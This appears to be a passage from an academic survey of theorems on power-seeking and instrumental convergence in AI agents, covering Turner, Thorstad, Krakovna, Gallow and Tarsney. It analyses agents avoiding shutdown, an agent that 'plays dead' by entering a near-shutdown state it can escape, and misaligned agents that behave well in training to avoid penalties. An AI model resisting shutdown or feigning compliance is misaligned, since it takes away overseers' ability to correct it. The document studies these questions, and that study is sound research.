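### Goals about whole histories

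In a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state. This sounds like a technicality, but the conclusion depends on it.

Suppose that after reaching the hub, the agent can move among B, C and D for ten steps by pressing one of three buttons at each step. After shutdown, the model still includes ten button presses, but they have no effect. We can count how many different things a goal could value after the hub and after shutdown. The last column gives the share of goals that favour the hub if each possibility's value is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution.

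| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after the hub | Share favouring the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state the agent ends up in | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
| Everything the agent sees and does | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

When goals can depend on everything the agent sees, convergence becomes much stronger, because ten free moves among three states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different histories and shutdown gives only one. Convergence disappears if goals can also depend on the agent's actions, because shutdown then gives as many histories as the hub. Pressing the left button ten times is a different history from pressing the right button ten times, even if neither does anything. Swapping the two sets of histories turns any goal that favours the hub into one that favours shutdown, and vice versa.

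This is the earlier problem that utility functions can be about anything, but here the functions on each side cancel out exactly. The result for the last row depends on counting the presses after shutdown as part of the history. If the history ended at shutdown, shutdown would again have only one history.

Recording the agent's actions inside the state has the same effect. *MDPs are not subjective*, a blog post defending the theorems, quotes an objector who imagines a student writing up every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's text, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and with independent rewards every state has the same POWER.

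One response is that most of these goals are absurd. A goal that assigns an unrelated number to each of 118,098 histories would take a very long description, whereas "end up in C" takes a few words. We could give simpler goals more weight, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes the goal. Goals about results would then count for more than arbitrary goals about histories. If they had 80% of the weight and the arbitrary goals had the other 20%, the share favouring the hub would be 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7.

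It is uncertain how much convergence a simplicity weighting restores. "Always press the left button" is also a simple goal, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer the hub. The swap argument helps somewhat, because a program for a goal that favours shutdown needs only a few extra instructions to exchange the rewards for A and B, which produces a goal that favours the hub. But if those instructions take 10 bits, the new goal is guaranteed only 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and if they take 100 bits, the guaranteed share is almost zero. The argument shows that a simplicity weighting can't rule out goals that favour the hub. Showing that such goals have most of the weight would require knowing more about which simple goals agents are likely to have.

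### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that if agents avoided shutdown because it is only one state, developers could easily solve the problem by replacing that state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent could move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it could never leave. Each state would correspond to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

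If a room of five idle states replaces shutdown in the one-or-three process, a far-sighted agent has eight places to end up, five in the room and three beyond the hub. If their rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so 5/8 of goals favour entering the room. With uniform rewards, the room has POWER of 5/6 and the hub still has 3/4. The same reasoning that implied most agents avoid shutdown now implies that most agents choose to be idle.

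Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which would give developers a simple way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the idle states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. We then can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

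The first answer is less reassuring for developers than it looks, because Dreamland has to offer more than everything the agent could do outside it, which might include building a larger Dreamland of its own. But the second answer does point to a real assumption, because the idle states may differ as little as the three cups of tea did. Suppose the five idle states count as one state under 90% of goals and as five under the rest. The share of goals that favours the hub is then 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 3/8, or about 0.71.

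A defender of the theorem can therefore keep the conclusion about shutdown, but has to argue that the differences between B, C and D matter to many goals and the differences between the idle states don't. This is quite plausible if B, C and D are different futures for a city and the idle states are different ways of counting sheep. But the argument then depends on what agents are likely to care about, which the theorem can't establish.

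### What counts as one state

A related objection is that whoever builds the model decides how many states there are. Someone who wanted the opposite result could describe shutdown as a million states that look alike, and most goals would then favour shutdown.

*MDPs are not subjective* replies that the agent's design and its task fix the states. A program that learns Pac-Man receives the game screen in a particular format, and its reward function can only distinguish states that differ in that format. The post rejects the suggestion that the ghost's "game over" screen is actually 5 googolplex different states as "both falsifiable and false". If the suggestion were true, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost.

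This is a good answer to the objection that the modeller can get any result by relabelling. It works less well against Dreamland, where developers would add real states that the agent could tell apart but might have no reason to care about.

The reply is also easier to apply to a video game than to an AI system acting in the world. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that the counting argument carries over to an agent that thinks directly about the reasons for and against being shut down. Such an agent might represent shutdown as one event or as many, depending on what happens afterwards to its project and the people around it. By definition, influence depends on which of these futures the agent can choose between. If it cannot affect what happens after it shuts down, shutdown is still a single lottery over those futures, however many there are.

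### From permuted goals to real ones

Even with the states settled, a majority of permutations may be weak evidence about a particular agent. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the values produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four options, which can be ranked in 24 orders. A crime ranks first in 18 of them, the same count as for the hub, but that doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

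Thorstad's 2024 paper similarly argues that AI developers choose and test goals instead of drawing them from an orbit, so the theorem shows at most that developers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The disagreement is about how often developers fail, and what kind of goal results when they do. Suppose 95% of the agents they train accept shutdown, and the other 5% have a random order of the rewards in the one-or-three process. About 0.05 × 3/4 = 3.75% of their agents would favour the hub. The theorem can justify the 3/4 if failures are random in this way, but estimating the 5% requires evidence about how developers train agents and what goals those agents learn.

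## 2021 to 2024: from perfect optimisers to trained agents

No real AI system follows an optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward. Learning algorithms produce policies that are good but not optimal, and developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Three papers attempted this between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, Turner came to think the original theorems had almost no bearing on real AI systems.

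### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the earlier counting argument doesn't require agents to be optimal. In that argument, swapping the rewards of two outcomes turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours keeping options open. This works for any agent whose choice changes when the rewards change, including many imperfect agents.

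Let S and L be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the agent's goal. A decision procedure is retargetable from S to L if rearranging the goal can move its choice from one to the other. More exactly, it is n-fold retargetable if it meets two conditions:

- For every θ that makes the agent likelier to end up in S than in L, there are n permutations of θ that each make L likelier than S.
- Different permutations never produce the same new goal, even when they start from different goals.

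The theorem is that in every orbit, at least n times as many goals make L more likely as make S more likely. The proof is that each goal that makes S more likely has n counterparts that make L more likely, and no two goals share a counterpart.

In the one-or-three example, S contains only A (shutdown), and L contains B, C and D. Swapping A with each of the other three gives n = 3. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 9, 5, 3 and 1 in some order, as before. The table groups the 24 possible orders by whether the agent is more likely to end up with A or with one of the other three.

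| How the agent chooses | A likelier | Equally likely | B, C or D likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Takes any outcome worth at least 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Takes any outcome worth at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Chooses in proportion to utility | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Always takes A | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe satisficers, agents that pick at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If the threshold is 1, all four outcomes are good enough. Three are beyond the hub and one is at shutdown, so the agent goes to the hub with probability 3/4 whatever the order. If the threshold is 4, only the 9 and the 5 are good enough. In half the orders, one of them is at shutdown and the other is beyond the hub, so the agent goes to the hub with probability 1/2. In the other half, both are beyond the hub, so the agent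 always goes there. The average probability of going to the hub is again 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4.

Ties like these are easy to miscount. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 favours survival in two of the six possible orders and is evenly split in the other four. Their caption, however, gives the share favouring survival as two-thirds.

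An agent that chooses in proportion to utility takes the outcome worth 9 half the time, because the four utilities add up to 18. Even when A is worth 9, this agent is as likely to keep its options open as to shut down. Turner and Tadepalli use a version with exponentials, called Boltzmann rationality, in which

P(x) = e^(u(x)/T) / Σ e^(u(y)/T).

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, the agent chooses the outcome worth 9 about 98% of the time. At T = 10, it does so only about 37% of the time, so it is more likely than not to go to the hub in all 24 orders.

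The agent in the last row has a fixed habit that doesn't change with its goal, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Every other agent in the table chooses using only the utilities, so averaged over all 24 orders, it picks each outcome equally often and goes to the hub with probability exactly 3/4.

This makes the result very general but weakens its link with usefulness. An agent that picks one of the four outcomes at random also goes to the hub three times out of four, although it has no goal that the hub could serve. The theorem is about where agents end up, and they may end up with more influence without having any use for it.

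The theorem assumes that the agent can reach whichever outcome it picks. If an agent instead chose its first move at random, rather than its final outcome, it would go to the hub only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Getting out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. Here θ is the reward that developers supply, and the imperfect training algorithm is the decision procedure. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from dangerous rooms. The reward is a fixed number of points for each item the agent holds at the end.

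DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for items elsewhere doesn't change what it learns. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If that algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, the reward for the key there must be higher than the reward for the sword. Swapping the two rewards would make the algorithm train an agent to leave and get the sword.

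Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will usually be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can train agents for many tasks. They argued in 2022 that agents at the time didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, and that the tendency would appear as training improved. Their theorem doesn't establish this prediction, because it covers most rearrangements of the reward rather than all of them, and developers might reliably supply one of the exceptions.

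### Goals that fit the training

Even a well-chosen reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour in training fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every training state. They then consider an agent that, in a situation it never encountered in training, can either enter a shutdown state, where it receives a reward once, or go on to states it can revisit, where it can receive rewards repeatedly.

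Suppose the agent in the one-or-three example is in this position, with a discount rate of 0.9 and no reward at the hub. Counting from the next step, shutdown gives its reward once. Staying at B gives B's reward at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times that reward. The shutdown argument then runs as follows.

1. Take a compatible goal that favours shutdown, such as 10 for A, 1 for B and less for C and D. Shutdown is worth 10 and staying at B is worth 9.
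2. Swap the rewards for A and B. Shutdown is now worth 1 and staying at B is worth 90, so the new goal favours avoiding shutdown.
3. The agent never visited either state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour as well as the old one did.
4. Swapping A with C or D also works, so each goal that favours shutdown has three compatible counterparts that don't.

With n places that the agent can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. This is Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applied only to goals that survive training. Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

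- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is far-sighted.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Changing the assumption about negative rewards can reverse the result. If the rewards for A, B, C and D are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only one goal in 2,916 favours shutdown in this example, far fewer than the quarter that the theorem allows. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, about 85% of goals favour shutdown, because an agent that shuts down receives a negative reward once, while an agent that stays anywhere else receives one many times.

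Step 3 also requires that nothing the agent could have done in training leads to the states whose rewards change, or that those rewards are too small or too distant to matter. It isn't enough that the agent never reached those states in training. If it could have opened a door to B but never did, moving a large reward to B might make opening the door better than what the agent actually did. The new goal would then no longer be compatible.

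The hardest assumption to defend is that training selects randomly among the goals compatible with it. In CoinRun, both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training, but the agent's later behaviour matched "reach the end". Training is evidently more likely to produce some compatible goals than others, and we can't tell which by counting them.

### When a safe agent stays safe

Developers may be able to start with an agent that they know accepts shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether such an agent would still accept shutdown if its environment changed slightly. The paper gives an example from earlier work of an agent that gets a negative reward everywhere except in a "death" state, where it gets zero. This agent shuts down as soon as it can, which is safe but not very useful.

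Their first theorem concerns agents that nearly maximise a known reward. If every policy within ε of the best reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches it in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two states count as similar if their rewards are close and taking the same action in both leads to similar states.

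The theorem requires that no other state in the new environment closely resembles shutdown. Without this condition, an agent might "play dead". Gunter and colleagues construct an environment where the agent enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but has a small chance of escaping it at each step. If that chance is 0.1%, the agent is still dormant after 100 steps about 90% of the time, so an observer could easily conclude it had shut down. However small the chance, nearly optimal agents in this environment never really shut down. Digital organisms in computer evolution experiments have behaved similarly.

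The second theorem is for language models and other systems with a fixed policy. The states include the model's internal representations of its input, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. Safety is the probability that the model eventually reaches shutdown. A small change in the environment can make this probability jump up but not down. For small enough changes, the fall per unit of change is less than

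(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (the number of shutdown states),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model takes longer to settle into a final state.

With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, this limit is 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. With λ = 0.99, the limit is 100 × 101 = 10,100, which would allow the same change to lower the probability by up to 10.1. No probability can fall by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

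Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice. Their definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while, do harm, and still count as safe if it shuts down later. Any agent given a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step would count as safe, even though it would take a million steps on average to shut down.

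Another difficulty is that a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two are likely to be further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance. The second theorem also assumes the model is fixed, so it doesn't cover further training.

### Motivational inertness

The counting theorems start from goals an agent might have had. Thorstad objects that these alternative goals are "motivationally inert", meaning that they are little help in predicting how the agent will behave. The stability theorems start instead from what the agent does.

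Thorstad's example uses an environment from Turner and colleagues with eight states. The agent starts in one of them and can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has three states, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. Listing the values for shutdown, the start, the left room and the right room in that order, one agent has

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1).

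This agent shuts down, because shutdown is worth 3 and every other state is worth less. Swapping the values for shutdown and the last state gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with those values enters the right room. Swapping shutdown with a state in the left room can give (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which favours the left room. Most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, but they don't affect what the original agent does, because it acts on its own values.

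The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. Thorstad sees no reason to think so, just as he sees none in the case of the person who could help or rob an old lady. He adds that Turner and colleagues' model includes no training or learning, so it cannot show how easily the agent's values might have been different.

Krakovna and Kramar do include training in their model, but only to rule out goals that are inconsistent with it. They still draw at random from the remaining goals, so Thorstad's objection still applies.

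### Turner's change of mind

Turner was once far more confident about the theorems. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also estimated a chance of about 70% that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

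In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier blog post explaining the theorems. Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The main complaint was that the post was unrealistic about what rewards do. The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in modern reinforcement learning, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Rewarding an agent for collecting coins strengthens whatever led it to the coins, which needn't be a desire for coins or for reward.

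The note recommended the paper with Tadepalli as more realistic. A year later, Turner (2024) dismissed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The essay's main argument comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who pointed out that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks can't learn to generalise.

There are 100 problems that add two single-digit numbers, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. If developers train a network on 90 of the problems, there are 19¹⁰ ways to answer the other ten, or about 6 trillion, and only one gets them all right. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the 90 problems, the network would almost certainly fail on the rest. In practice, networks trained on addition generalise to new problems, so counting functions is a bad way to predict what training produces.

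Turner suggests that a better argument would have to estimate how many settings of a network's parameters lead to each kind of behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to do. The essay disputes the idea that ordinary language-model training would produce dangerous schemers by default. It doesn't argue that alignment is easy, and it sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about very long training on rewards for real outcomes, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because it might produce agents with broad goals.

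The addition example counts directly against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of random selection. It is a weaker objection to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which can be applied to a training algorithm as it is, including its tendency to generalise, by counting the rewards that developers might supply. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so that count isn't a forecast either.

### How strongly training would have to select

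The best reply is that the theorems show what follows if training leaves many goals possible, and that which goals training selects is an empirical question. The count then gives a starting estimate, which evidence about training can change substantially.

Suppose that a goal favouring shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and that training is k times as likely to produce the first goal as any one of the others. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

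n / (n + k).

In the one-or-three example, n is 3. With no selection, k is 1 and the probability is 3/4. It falls to 1/2 when k is 3 and to 1% when k is 297. With 1,000 places to go instead of three, k would have to be 99,000 to bring the probability down to 1%. The theorems therefore show how strongly training has to select, and the required strength grows with the number of different things the agent could do if it kept running.

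Numbers like 99,000 aren't implausible. The network that learns addition learns one function rather than any of trillions of others that fit its training examples equally well, because the examples follow a rule that networks learn more easily than a list of exceptions. For shutdown, k might be just as large if "stop when people tell you to" is an easy rule to learn and the training contains plenty of examples of it. If shutdown never comes up in training, it is much less clear why k would be large.

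Training might even favour the wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable agent with a misaligned goal would behave well during training if it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the misaligned goal. Examples of accepting shutdown would then do little to distinguish agents that will always accept it from agents waiting for a better opportunity to refuse. This reasoning depends on the agent already having a misaligned goal and understanding its situation, and a counting argument does not establish either.

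The rewards themselves may also favour influence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Suppose people give an assistant high ratings for building up a budget surplus because they plan to spend it later. Training could produce an assistant that values the surplus itself and resists spending it. Such an assistant would seek resources as a final goal, so its behaviour would be evidence about its training and not about instrumental convergence.

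## 2023 to 2025: what choice looks like when goals are drawn at random

The theorems about Markov decision processes assume a fairly specific kind of goal, in which an agent adds up discounted rewards. Two philosophers tested instrumental convergence without that assumption, using only expected utility and randomly drawn goals. Gallow, in a draft circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, concluded that random goals favour certain kinds of choice, but mostly not the ones on Bostrom's list. Tarsney concluded in 2025 that power is a convergent instrumental goal, although no ranking by power can cover every pair of options.

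These results don't contradict each other. Much of the difference comes from what each philosopher lets an agent care about.

### Worlds and random desires

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat them as randomly drawn. Many critics dispute both points. Gallow then sets a low bar for convergence. When the agent has n acts to choose from, an act meets the bar if the agent has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it, so with ten acts a chance of 11% is enough.

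A world, in Gallow's sense, is a way everything could turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number. Worlds can contain more or less detail. In a small-world decision, the same world could follow from two acts. In a grand-world decision, every world includes the act the agent chose, or at least some consequence that only that act could have. "Having tea" is a small world for someone who could walk to the café or take the bus. "Having tea after a walk" and "having tea after a bus ride" are grand worlds, and the tea-drinker may prefer one to the other.

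Suppose an agent can bring about any of three worlds for certain, or press a button that picks one of them at random. If these are small worlds, the button is never the single best act, whatever the agent desires, because another act is certain to produce its favourite world. If they are grand worlds, an agent that enjoys surprises may like the button best. Gallow proves that for every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make that act the best one.

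Gallow uses grand worlds because real agents can care about how they get their results. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, might not want to interrupt its calculations to take apart humanity for raw materials.

Desires count as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each world's value is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
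- Learning the value of some worlds says nothing about the value of others.

The uniform draws in the one-or-three example satisfy all of these.

### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow's central result is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. The proof is fairly technical, but there is a shorter way to see why the result is true.

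1. Let P_X(W) be the probability of world W if the agent does X, and D(W) the value of W. The advantage of X over Y is Σ [P_X(W) − P_Y(W)] × D(W).
2. Measure every D(W) from μ. The probabilities in the brackets add up to zero, so this leaves the advantage unchanged.
3. Now reverse the sign of every D(W). The reversed desires are as likely as the original ones, and they turn an advantage for X into an equal advantage for Y.

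No act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best option, because it would have to be better than every alternative, and it has only a 50% chance of being better than any particular one.

In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act also has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. An act beats its first rival with probability 1/2. Beating that rival is some evidence that the act is good, so its chance of beating the next one is at least 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining rival. With three acts, each one's chance of being the best is therefore between 25% and 50%.

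### A bias towards leaving less to chance

To find out which acts are likelier to come first, Gallow adds the assumption that all worlds' values come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of act X then has a standard deviation of σ × ‖P_X‖, where

‖P_X‖ = √(Σ P_X(W)²).

This magnitude is 1 if X has one certain result, about 0.71 if it has two equally likely results, and 0.5 if it has four. An act with many possible results averages over their utilities, so its expected utility is rarely very high or very low. An extreme expected utility is more likely for an act with one certain result, and the best act on a menu usually has an extreme expected utility.

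Suppose one act has a single guaranteed result and two others each have four equally likely results. The first act is best for about 40% of goals and worst for about 40%, while each of the others is best for about 30%. In Gallow's own example, three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being best.

These differences are small, and when there are more acts to choose from, the chance of choosing any particular one can be low. Gallow compares the bias to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

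It is also unclear whether this bias favours anything on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may find its later choices harder to predict, so cognitive enhancement could leave more to chance. The survival of a new and disruptive agent might make history less predictable too. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they responded.

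### Having more choices later

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should plan when it faces several choices in a row. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first step accordingly.

Gallow shows the difference with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand over 1. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will hand over the paperclip only if it doesn't know the prediction. If it is sophisticated, it foresees this and gives up 90 paperclips to avoid being told, which leaves it with 9 after it hands over 1. If it is resolute, it keeps to the plan of handing over 1 paperclip and ends up with 99.

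In simpler cases, both kinds of agent tend to keep their options open. In the earlier example, which Gallow calls Take or Wait, an agent can take today's prize or wait for another. With ten prizes there are ten plans, and nine of them begin by waiting. The plans leave equally little to chance, so a resolute agent is equally likely to choose each one and waits with probability 9/10. A sophisticated agent compares today's prize with the best of the other nine, so it also waits with probability 9/10.

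The same mechanism can favour keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between a and b tomorrow, and can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose a. It can reach three worlds: keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If the values of these worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, then for two-thirds of goals the best world is one where the agent keeps its desires.

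Gallow calls this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and expects the bias to appear in many other decisions, though not all. One exception involves an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. If the agent follows its desires for ten presses, it presses the left button five times. If it avoids the left button to protect its present desire, it never presses that button.

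Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is compatible with this because it concerns how many random goals favour keeping desires in a given decision. In the example above, a third of them favour the change.

### Russian roulette

An agent that favours having more choices later doesn't necessarily favour staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again.

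If the game allows at most two rounds, it has five possible endings: the agent stops at once, dies in the first round, survives the first round and stops, dies in the second round, or survives both. An agent's desires can cover what happens after its death, so for an agent with random desires, dying is on average no worse than any other ending. If the utility of each ending is drawn independently from a normal distribution, about 64% of goals favour playing at least once, compared with 50% when only one round is available.

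This depends on the safe option leading to no further choices, but staying alive usually leads to many. If both options let a surviving agent choose among three further outcomes, about 55% of random goals favour the safe option. Gallow is right that the bias isn't towards survival as such, but the bias slightly favours survival in decisions where death is the main thing that would reduce an agent's later choices.

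### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow treats the even-odds result as evidence against most of Bostrom's list. In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen objected that the result compares pairs of plans and so doesn't show what the best plans have in common. One plan might make a million small edits to the world, while another improves the agent's technology first and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Random goals are equally likely to favour either plan, but almost all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

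The one-or-three example shows how both can be true. It has one plan for each of its four outcomes, and each plan beats any other plan for half of all goals. But three of the four plans start by keeping a choice open, so that first step is best for 3/4 of goals. The even-chance limit applies to single plans, not to a step that many plans share.

Gallow counts plans this way in *Take or Wait*, so Gallow and Gillen agree on the mathematics. Gallow replied to Gillen that an early step which opens up more plans may also make their results less predictable. These biases work in opposite directions, and Gallow didn't know which would be stronger.

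In a small model, a slider starts at 0 and an agent has three steps. In each step, the agent can leave the slider alone or move it one notch either way. It can also use the first step to get better technology, after which each move covers ten notches. Without the technology, the slider can end at any of the seven positions from −3 to 3. With it, the agent has two moves left, and the slider can end at −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20.

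If the value of each position is drawn independently, 6/11 of goals favour the small moves, 4/11 favour the technology and 1/11 are indifferent. But if positions within a few notches of each other are worth the same, everything from −3 to 3 counts as one result. The technology can produce that result and four others, so 4/5 of goals favour it and none favour the small moves.

Gillen's argument therefore works much better if agents value similar results similarly. Gillen's proposed model has this feature because it draws goals from a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that usually gives nearby points similar values.

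### Are the values of different worlds independent?

Another commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion but rejected the independence assumption for the same reason, that worlds sharing most of their features should have similar values. Thorstad relied on a similar idea about the idle states in Dreamland.

The even-odds result still holds if the worlds' values are correlated but jointly normal, because the reversed desires are still as likely as the original ones. But correlation can nearly eliminate the bias towards leaving less to chance. Take an act with 100 equally likely results. If their values are independent, the act's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ/10. If the values of any two results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.95σ, close to the σ of an act with one certain result. How much an act "leaves to chance" should therefore depend on whether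 its possible results differ in ways the agent might care about.

Gallow defended the distribution as the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, and asked critics what they would use instead. The commenter thought the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training produces. This would make instrumental convergence an empirical question, as the earlier objections to counting goals also suggested.

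### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney tries to avoid the problem by assuming less about how goals are drawn. The distribution has to meet only three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- Every region of possible utility functions that has some volume has some probability.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

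The utilities needn't be independent or symmetric around a mean. Without that symmetry, a random goal may not be equally likely to favour each option. Suppose an agent can have A for certain or toss a coin between B and C. If nearly all goals give roughly 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two, about 2/3 of them favour the coin toss. If nearly all give roughly 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other two, about 2/3 favour A.

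Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries, which are probability distributions over those outcomes. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. Since the agent can randomise between policies, its set includes every point on the straight line between any two lotteries in the set.

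Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. It breaks ties at random. Power in that sense is

- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one,
- strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher position, and
- absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

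"Always" here covers every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions. Tarsney examines four ways of ranking positions.

| Power relation | What the more powerful position offers | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
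| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | Yes | Yes | No |

### Inclusion and interiority

Let S be the smaller set of lotteries and T the larger one. The basic inequality shows that no goal favours S. To prove that inclusion is strictly convergent, Tarsney has to show that a randomly drawn goal has a positive probability of favouring T.

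1. Pick a lottery l that is in T but not in S. Because S has no gaps or dents, a straight line can separate l from all of S. With more than three outcomes, a flat surface does the same job.
2. Moving across the line towards l raises the probability of some outcomes and lowers that of others. Choose utilities for which this is always an improvement. The lottery l then has a higher expected utility than anything in S.
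3. Changing the utilities very slightly leaves l ahead. A whole region of utility functions therefore favours T, and by the second condition that region has positive probability.

If T is strictly better under a share q of goals and no better or worse under the rest, an agent that breaks ties evenly at random chooses T with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than 1/2. In the version of the one-or-three example where A stays available later, q is 3/4, so the agent keeps the choice with probability 7/8. Convergence isn't absolute, because keeping the choice has no advantage under the other quarter of goals.

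Interiority has an even simpler proof. T contains every lottery sufficiently close to the best lottery in S for a given goal. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it prefers one outcome to another and can move a little probability from the worse to the better. The resulting lottery is still in T and has a higher expected utility than anything in S. For example, an agent facing only an equal chance of three outcomes would prefer to be able to raise the probability of any one it chose from 1/3 to 0.34, unless it valued all three equally.

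### When the outcomes are different ones

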